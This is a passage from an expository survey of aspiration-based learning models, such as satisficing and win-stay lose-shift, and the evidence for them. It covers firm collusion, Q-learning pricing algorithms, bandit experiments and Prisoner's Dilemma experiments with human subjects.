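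Firms in Dixon's economy face much the same disappointments, but two firms that have found cooperation stay together and never meet a defector, so cooperating pairs accumulate. When firms change partners every period, a cooperator can meet a defector at any time and lose its good result.

Jörg Oechssler (2001), in *Cooperation as a Result of Learning with Aspiration Levels*, reached a conclusion similar to Dixon's. He showed that win-stay, lose-shift leads to cooperation in a class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma and Cournot oligopoly if the aspiration equals the current population average.

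### One step up or down

Firms may be able to collude without knowing anyone else's profits. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Through Trial & Error to Collusion*, studied firms that change their output by one small step each period. A firm repeats its last step if that step raised its profit and reverses direction otherwise. This is win-stay, lose-shift applied to changes in output rather than output levels, with the previous period's profit as the aspiration.

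In the duopoly from the table, suppose a larger and a smaller firm move in steps of 0.01 and have both been cutting output.

| Period | Outputs | Price | Profits | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32, 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.1440, 0.1035 | both cut |
| 2 | 0.31, 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.1457, 0.1034 | larger cuts, smaller raises |
| 3 | 0.30, 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.1410, 0.1081 | both raise |
| 4 | 0.31, 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.1395, 0.1080 | both cut |
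| 5 | 0.30, 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.1410, 0.1081 | both cut |
| 6 | 0.29, 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.1421, 0.1078 | larger cuts, smaller raises |

When both firms cut output, the price rises, and the larger firm gains more because it has more to sell. The smaller firm's profit therefore falls first, and that firm reverses direction while the larger one keeps cutting. The gap between the firms narrows from 0.09 in period 1 to 0.07 by period 3 and 0.05 in period 7.

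Once their outputs are about equal, the firms adjust output together, almost as a single company would. At the Cournot equilibrium, neither can gain by changing its output alone. But if both cut output by 0.01, each firm's profit rises from 0.1111 to 0.1142, so both cut again. They continue until they pass the output that maximizes joint profit, then reverse direction and stay close to it.

Huck and colleagues proved that, with small steps and rare mistakes, two firms with identical costs end up close to the highest joint profit. If their costs differ, the firms reach some Pareto-efficient outcome. The proof covers only duopolies, but in simulations with two to ten identical firms, output always converged to the joint optimum. Without mistakes, some groups got stuck in inefficient cycles. This happened in none of the duopolies but in 20% of the markets with ten firms.

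The result depends on firms moving at the same time. As Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) explain in *From Imitation to Collusion*, firms that follow this rule but take turns end up at the Cournot equilibrium. Each firm then sees the effect of its own change separately, so it moves toward its best reply. When firms move at the same time, each mistakes the effect of both changes for the effect of its own, which leads them to the collusive output.

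### Laboratory markets

Dixon, Sbriglia and Somma (2006), in *Learning to collude*, tested whether people behave like the firms in Dixon's model. They ran ten sessions of up to 81 "days", with nine or ten students in each. Every day, each student chose one of six production rules, such as always producing the Cournot output or copying the rival's output, and played it against everyone else in the session. In the basic version, students learned only their own profit for the day and the average profit. In the other version, they could also pay to see another student's rule and profit.

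Firms would have earned 648 a day by colluding and 576 at the Cournot equilibrium. Over the last ten days, average profits were 565 and 591 in two sessions and between 600 and 641 in the other eight. Dixon and colleagues concluded that those eight sessions were converging toward collusion.

It is less clear that aspirations were responsible. Dixon and colleagues looked closely at 17 students in two sessions. For 11 of them, rule changes were more closely linked to below-average earnings than to a fall in their own profit. But these students were not especially likely to choose collusive rules, so the data didn't support that part of the hypothesis.

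The design also differed from Dixon's model in two ways. Students met all the others every day instead of facing one fixed rival, and copying was a best reply to copying, since two copiers earned 72 each and no other rule earned more against a copier. A student who looked for the most profitable rule could therefore have ended up colluding too.

The evidence on continuing or reversing is also mixed. In an earlier experiment by Huck and colleagues, the rule correctly predicted the direction of 80% of changes in output, but total output was far from the collusive level. They point out that the students usually moved by more than one step, and that the theory requires everyone to follow the rule.

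Another possible reason is that such experiments were too short, usually lasting about 50 periods. Friedman and colleagues shortened each period to four seconds so their 72 students could play 1,200 periods. The students formed markets of two or three firms and got new rivals after 400 and 800 periods. They saw everyone's output and profit, but not how profits depended on output. The table gives the median output per firm and the three benchmarks.

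| | Highest joint profit | Cournot equilibrium | Perfect competition | Periods 1–50 | Periods 801–1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 0.1 | 3 | 6 | 4.54 | 0.28 |
| Three firms | 0.1 | 2.67 | 4 | 3.46 | 2.08 |

In the first 50 periods, markets were very competitive, as in earlier experiments. Output then fell past the Cournot level without stopping. In markets with two firms, it came close to the fully collusive level, and median profit rose from about 24 to 69, nearly the maximum.

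At first the students mostly copied the most profitable firm, the habit that leads to perfect competition. Later they tended to match their rivals' average output, regardless of how profitable it was. Throughout, they showed some tendency to continue profitable changes and reverse unprofitable ones. Matching keeps firms' outputs close together, so they can cut output in step. It also punishes any firm that produces more, because the others soon do the same.

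Friedman and colleagues think students probably gave up copying because they were dissatisfied with their low profits and knew that higher ones were possible. That explanation would be consistent with an aspiration model, but the statistical models they fitted to the data don't include an aspiration level. Best replies played hardly any role. When asked afterward, most students knew that a firm could gain by breaking a collusive arrangement, but very few knew the best reply to the Cournot output.

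Collusion was harder to reach with more firms. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in *From Imitation to Collusion – A Comment*, ran similar 1,200-period experiments with six two-firm markets and six four-firm markets. Three of the duopolies sustained the highest joint profit, and the other three settled near the Cournot equilibrium. None of the four-firm markets colluded permanently. One came close around period 800 but returned to the Cournot level, and average output across the six four-firm markets stayed above that level throughout. The same students stayed together for the whole experiment, which should have made collusion easier.

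### Do pricing algorithms punish each other?

Many firms now let software set their prices, which raises the question of whether programs can learn to collude. In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published an influential simulation of two Q-learners. Each chose among 15 prices and remembered both firms' last prices. The learners gradually experimented less and ended up charging well above the Nash equilibrium price. When the researchers forced one learner to undercut its rival for one period, the rival cut its price too, and then both returned to the old level. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to sustain high prices by punishing deviations.

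Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reached a different conclusion after training 1,024 pairs in the same environment. On a scale from 0 for the Nash price to 1 for the monopoly price, their pairs averaged 0.67, and they reacted to forced price cuts as Calvano and colleagues had found. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then switched off learning and tested what the programs would do in other situations:

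- The programs reacted to a forced price increase in much the same way as to a price cut. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point, whatever had disturbed them.
- Undercutting for one period and then returning to the old strategy didn't pay in 92% of pairs. But the best possible deviation, calculated from the partner's actual strategy, raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average.
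- When they matched programs from different pairs, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that prices stay high because the programs stop experimenting before they discover the profitable deviations. If punishment had kept prices high, the best deviation should not have been profitable. Their main simulations stopped after two million steps, whether or not behavior had stabilized, but in five pairs trained until it had, the best deviation still gained 10.4%. The results apply to one type of Q-learner in one simulated market, and high prices depended partly on the small number of prices available. With 200 prices instead of 15, the average fell from 0.64 to 0.23.

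Other Q-learners do learn to punish. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) trained a pricing program against copies of itself, and the program learned win-stay, lose-shift. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a proof that two Q-learners can learn this rule in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The proof assumes that both use the same table of estimates and that the initial estimates are optimistic.

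### High prices from a simple mistake

Some pricing programs reach high prices even though they are too simple to punish rivals. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) analyzed firms that set random prices for an initial period. Each firm then fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales, ignoring its rivals' prices, and charges the price that would maximize its profit if the line were correct.

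Suppose a firm's sales are 10, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price, and production costs nothing. The firm loses two units of sales if it alone raises its price by $1, but only one if its rival does the same. A firm whose prices have always moved in step with its rival's therefore underestimates how many customers it would lose by raising its price alone. It concludes that its sales are 10 minus its price and charges the monopoly price of $5, whereas the Nash equilibrium price is $3.33. Firms that adjust their output in step make the same kind of mistake.

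The firms' initial random prices are independent, but Baek and colleagues showed that their later prices can become correlated and stay that way. If the firms start with similar prices on the same side of the Nash price, their prices end up above it. If all firms experiment around the same average price and that average is below the Nash price, prices can eventually rise to the monopoly level. High prices also arose in simulations based on the rental market in Greater Boston.

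Continued experimentation removes the mistake. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies firms that use the same kind of estimate but keep making independent random changes to their prices. If these experiments don't fade out, each firm can separate the effect of its own price from the effect of its rivals' prices, and prices converge to the Nash equilibrium. If the experiments fade too quickly, prices can settle at many levels, some competitive and some close to collusive. Wu and Zeevi also found that a firm that takes its rivals' prices into account earns more than one that ignores them. If all firms do so, prices again converge to the Nash equilibrium, so ignoring rivals is not a reliable way to collude.

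### How pricing algorithms differ from aspiration learners

Like Dixon's firms, these programs can keep prices high without an agreement. In both cases a profitable deviation exists, but neither the firms nor the programs look for it or try it.

A firm in Dixon's model stops experimenting when its profit is high enough, and starts again if its profit falls below the average. A Q-learner in Calvano and colleagues' simulation instead reduces its experiments on a schedule set by its programmers, and stops however low its profits are. It has no standard for a good enough profit. It estimates what each price will earn and picks the price with the highest estimate, so it is a maximizer with incomplete information, as are the firms that fit a line to their past sales.

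Optimistic initial estimates have an effect similar to a high initial aspiration. Every price the program tries earns less than expected, so the untried prices look better and the program keeps searching.

The two kinds of learner would also respond differently to a new rival. If two of Dixon's firms that had been colluding in different markets were paired with each other, both would still aspire to the economy's average profit, and if they fell short of it, they would search until they colluded again. The Q-learners' high prices depended on the partner each program had trained with. Calvano and colleagues found that rematched programs needed tens of thousands more periods of learning to recover even part of the lost profit.

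## What people do in experiments

Students in laboratory markets often came close to colluding, but it was unclear whether aspirations were the reason. Simpler tasks test this better because they leave fewer other explanations.

In 2011 the economists Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin tested Simon's original idea that people search until they find a good-enough option. Each option was an amount of money written as a string of additions and subtractions, so subjects had to work out its value. They could change their selection at any time, and the computer paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment. Subjects therefore had a reason to switch whenever they found a better option, which let the researchers follow each search step by step. Most subjects went through the options one at a time and stopped once they found one above a certain value, their reservation level.

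### A higher target, less exploration

In a bandit problem, trying an option once doesn't reveal its value. *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation* describes four bandit experiments in which the researchers gave subjects an aspiration. Subjects played a manager who invested in one of three products each round, for at least 50 rounds. The products paid an average of $25, $20 and $15 in virtual dollars, and any payoff could be up to $10 higher or lower. Some subjects read that the previous manager had averaged $25 a round and that they should aim to beat this. For the others, the figure was $20.

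People commonly expect a higher target to lead to more exploration. In the behavioral theory of the firm, which Richard Cyert and James March developed in the 1960s, organizations search for alternatives when their results fall short of their aspirations, and results fall short more often when aspirations are higher.

The opposite happened. Among 193 subjects recruited online, those with the high target chose the best arm an average of 29.1 times in 50 rounds, compared with 26.3 for those with the moderate target, a difference of a little over half a standard deviation. The high-target group chose the worst arm 7.9 times instead of 9.9. They also explored slightly more narrowly, since 39% of their choices of inferior arms were of the worst arm, compared with 42% for the moderate-target group. They earned about 2% more.

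The proposed explanation is that people sort payoffs into successes and failures. The table shows roughly how often each arm meets each target.

| Arm's mean payoff | Meets the $25 target | Meets the $20 target |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 55% | 80% |
| $20 | 30% | 55% |
| $15 | 5% | 30% |

The best arm succeeds 50 percentage points more often than the worst under either target. But under the high target, the worst arm fails almost every time, so a subject soon gives up on it. It has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in two tries, compared with 51% under the moderate target. Subjects therefore see more mixed evidence under the moderate target and take longer to settle on an arm.

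In the usual account, failure makes people more willing to try other options. In this task, failure also showed them which arms to avoid, and this second effect was apparently stronger. The result may not hold for much higher targets. With a $40 target, every arm would always fail, and a learner that recorded only successes and failures could not tell the arms apart.

Subjects knew that payoffs might change, and in the other three experiments the payoffs did change after round 30. The next table shows how often subjects chose the arm that was best at the time.

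| Subjects | New mean payoffs | Rounds | High target | Moderate target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 US students | $20, $15, $25 | 31–50 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 73 recruited online | $20, $15, $25 | 31–50 | 4.1 | 8.0 |
| The same 73 | $20, $15, $25 | 61–80 | 13.8 | 10.1 |
| 77 Singapore students | $25, $20, $30 | 31–50 | 3.3 | 8.1 |

Someone choosing at random would pick the best arm 6.7 times in 20 rounds. Just after the change, subjects with the high target picked it less often than that, because they had learned to avoid the arm that was now best. With more time, they overtook the others. In the last experiment, their favorite arm still paid $25 on average, so nothing prompted them to look for the arm that now paid $30.

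### An unannounced change in demand

People reacted much faster in an experiment that Eric Friedman, Scott Shenker and Barry Sopher ran with Mikhael Shor. *Learning to Respond* (Shor, 2001) used the data to compare learning models. Each subject moved a slider between 0 and 100 for ten minutes and saw a new payoff every second. Subjects didn't know that the slider set a monopolist's output, what a good payoff was, or when payoffs might change.

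At first the best output was 40, which paid 60. For 56 subjects, demand changed after seven minutes. An output of 40 now paid about 89, but the new optimum, an output of 60, paid 100. For another 22 subjects, the change came after five minutes and affected only outputs above 45. Someone producing 40 still got 60, although an output of 60 now paid 80.

A satisficer with a fixed aspiration of 60 would have stayed at 40 in both cases. But the median subject in the first group found the new optimum within 100 seconds, and the second group took only slightly longer. Subjects typically stayed at one output for a while, swept through the whole range and then settled again. In informal interviews, they said they had worked out what a good payoff was and tried to maintain it, but sometimes checked whether they could do better. These checks resemble the occasional upward pushes that lead Gilboa and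 Schmeidler's learner to the best arm.

The payoffs also did not vary randomly, so participants could detect a change from a single unexpected payoff. In the bandit experiments, they could easily mistake a change of $5 or $10 for chance.

Shor fitted ten learning models to the first group's choices. One, called satisficing, is adapted from the model by Karandikar and colleagues, except that a tremble can move the aspiration to any possible payoff. In a variant called evolving aspirations, larger surpluses also reinforce an action more strongly. Most of the others are versions of a model by Alvin Roth and Ido Erev, in which a learner chooses each action with probability proportional to the payoffs it has accumulated. The table gives the models' average errors, where zero means a perfect prediction.

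| Model | Fitted to each subject | Fitted to all subjects together | Predicting the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | 0.554 | 0.757 | 0.816 |
| Evolving aspirations | 0.575 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Roth–Erev, with forgetting and experiments | 0.620 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Roth–Erev, basic | 0.817 | 0.852 | 0.879 |
| Random choice | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Always the optimum | 0.970 | 0.970 | 1.388 |

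Satisficing did best on all three measures, but an error of 0.757 is much closer to random choice than to a perfect prediction. When everyone shared one set of parameters, its advantage came entirely from the seven minutes before the change. In the last three minutes, its error was 0.879 and five other models did better. Its success with the second group is stronger evidence, because Shor did not refit the model to those subjects and it had the lowest error after the change.

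The comparison also gives some support to the idea that aspirations adapt. Adding a fixed reference point to the basic Roth–Erev model reduced the error from 0.852 to 0.824, and letting the reference point follow payoffs reduced it to 0.794. But both versions did worse than random choice after the change, because their learners had accumulated so much experience with the old optimum that they hardly shifted away from it.

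None of the ten models can generalize from one output to similar ones. People who have tried an output of 50 have some idea of what 51 will earn, but the models have to try both. When Shor let the models use all 101 outputs, none of them followed the data closely over ten minutes, so the published comparison sorts the outputs into ten groups.

### Win-stay, lose-shift among students

In *Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wedekind and Milinski (1996) found that subjects mostly cooperated, which gives the highest joint payoff, whether they moved at the same time or took turns. They classified 70% of subjects as playing win-stay, lose-shift and 30% as playing something like generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection.

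In the study, 58 first-year biology students in Bern played for money, according to Frozen Evolution's textbook account, *In the real world, where the players sometimes make mistakes*. Players of win-stay, lose-shift differed most clearly from the others after defecting on a cooperator. They almost always defected again because the defection had paid off, while the others almost always cooperated.

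Win-stay, lose-shift seemed to do better when players moved at the same time, and generous tit-for-tat earned more when they took turns, as theory predicts. But subjects kept to the same strategy in both games, so they were not simply choosing whichever worked better.

Students who played win-stay, lose-shift did better than the pure rule would have, losing less to defectors and exploiting cooperators more readily. An adaptive aspiration could explain both differences, as it did for Masuda and Nakamura's simulated learners. So could a longer memory, and Frozen Evolution reports that the students used information from several earlier rounds.

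Later experiments give mixed evidence on whether people use win-stay, lose-shift. In one by Pedro Dal Bó and colleagues, subjects chose from a list of strategies instead of playing round by round. They preferred always defecting, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, which cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. They did not use win-stay, lose-shift. In *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner’s dilemma experiments* (2022), Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues instead let subjects play freely for 100 rounds, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Among subjects who kept the same partner, the researchers found groups whose play resembled win-stay, lose-shift, tit-for-tat, constant cooperation and constant defection.

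Rossetti and Hilbe (2023) review experiments on repeated games in *Direct reciprocity among humans*. They conclude that theory is good at describing when people cooperate, but has difficulty predicting which strategies they use when a game has no known last round.

### Moody cooperators

In larger groups, many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate more if others have just cooperated. Some experiments have found a "moody" version, in which people who cooperated in the previous round respond this way, but those who defected pay little attention to what the others did.

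Ezaki and colleagues showed how Bush–Mosteller learning can produce this pattern even if players never see what others do. They simulated 100 learners on a grid, each playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbors for 25 rounds. Each learner took the same action toward all its neighbors and compared its average payoff with a fixed aspiration. Their payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give the following averages.

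| Neighbors who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's average payoff | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Defector's average payoff | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

If the aspiration is 0.5, a cooperator is disappointed only when none of its neighbors cooperate. When more of them cooperate, the cooperator is more likely to cooperate again. A defector at this aspiration is satisfied whatever its neighbors do, so their cooperation can only strengthen its habit of defecting.

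With an aspiration of 2, which corresponds to win-stay, lose-shift, moody cooperation disappears. A defector with no cooperating neighbors is disappointed and becomes more likely to cooperate, while a cooperator in the same position becomes less likely to. People, by contrast, cooperate more often if they cooperated last time. In the simulations, moody cooperation appeared only when the aspiration was roughly between 0 and 1. If people do learn this way, mutual defection satisfies them, and their aspirations are too low to guarantee the lasting cooperation that Bush–Mosteller learners can reach with higher aspirations.

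In *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (2017), Horita, Takezawa and colleagues had 200 Japanese students play two games in groups of four, for 20 rounds each. One was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating cost a player 15 yen and gave each of the other three 10 yen. The other was a public goods game in which each player put up to 25 yen into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each yen contributed returned only 0.4 yen to the contributor, so a player earned most by giving nothing, whatever the others did, although the group earned most if everyone gave everything. Half of the students stayed in the same group throughout each game, and the rest changed groups every round.

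Cooperation declined over time in both games. The table shows the average squared error of four models. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model that always predicted a 50% chance of cooperation would score 0.25.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma, same group | Prisoner's Dilemma, new groups | Public goods, same group | Public goods, new groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
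| Moody conditional cooperation | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Bush–Mosteller | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Roth–Erev | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Bush–Mosteller learning fits about as well as any of the other models, but this is not good evidence of satisficing. In both games, the best-fitting aspiration was below the lowest possible payoff, so every payoff reinforced the last action and only the strength of the reinforcement varied. The Roth–Erev model, which has no aspiration here, did about equally well.

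The students' behavior also differed from the moody pattern in earlier experiments. When groups stayed together, even students who had just defected were more likely to cooperate if others had cooperated.

Habit may explain part of the learning model's good fit. Some people defect in nearly every round whatever happens. In a learning model, each defection can reinforce the next, so the model soon predicts that these people will always defect. The two models of conditional cooperation use only the previous round, so they can't distinguish a habitual defector from someone who has defected once.

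Horita and colleagues also tested directional learning in the public goods game. Under this rule, players who earned more after changing their contribution move further in the same direction, like the firms that change output one step at a time. The rule fitted the data worse than the other four models. But in 2015, Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Heinrich Nax and Stuart West had concluded that this kind of payoff-based learning explains why contributions decline. Horita and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to statistical methods. The 2015 study used regressions to test whether the rule helped predict contributions, whereas Horita and colleagues compared how well complete models fitted the data.

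Bush–Mosteller learning may be a useful summary of group behavior. Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, found that simulated learners of this kind cooperate more in a fixed network under approximately the same conditions as people do. But a learner that matches average behavior may not be a good stand-in for a person. Kulkarni and Brunswicker (2024), in *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation*, used such learners to train a program that encourages cooperation, but did not test it on people.

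### Inferring an aspiration from choices

Observers can infer little about a player's aspiration, even from perfect win-stay, lose-shift play. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, aspirations of 1.1 and 2.9 lead to the same choices. Observers can infer even less when two players cooperate in every round. As Rossetti and Hilbe point out, the players may be unconditional cooperators, or they may be playing tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Observers could tell these strategies apart only if someone defected, perhaps by mistake.

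Gradual learning provides more information about a player's aspiration because the size of each adjustment depends on the distance between the payoff and the aspiration. But the size also depends on how strongly the player reacts. A payoff of 3 has the same effect on a player with an aspiration of 2 as on one with an aspiration of 1 who reacts half as strongly. Researchers can tell these two cases apart only if the player receives several different payoffs, which is least likely once behavior has settled.

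Montero-Porras and colleagues found that sessions of fewer than 25 rounds mostly capture people learning the game. If an aspiration moves 1% of the way toward each payoff, it covers only 18% of the distance to a constant payoff in 20 rounds and 63% in 100, so a 20-round experiment can hardly distinguish a slowly adapting aspiration from a fixed one. Many of the theorems about cooperation, however, assume slow adaptation and describe behavior after a very long time.

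Assigning a target avoids some of this guesswork, but subjects may not adopt it or may revise it as they play. In the first of the bandit experiments, the high-target group averaged about $22 a round and the moderate-target group slightly less. If aspirations had depended only on earnings, the two groups would soon have had nearly the same aspirations. But in the 80-round version, they still behaved differently in the last 20 rounds, long after the payoffs had changed and both groups had needed to learn again. This suggests that the assigned targets still mattered, although the experiment had only 73 subjects and choices alone can't show what they were aiming for by then.
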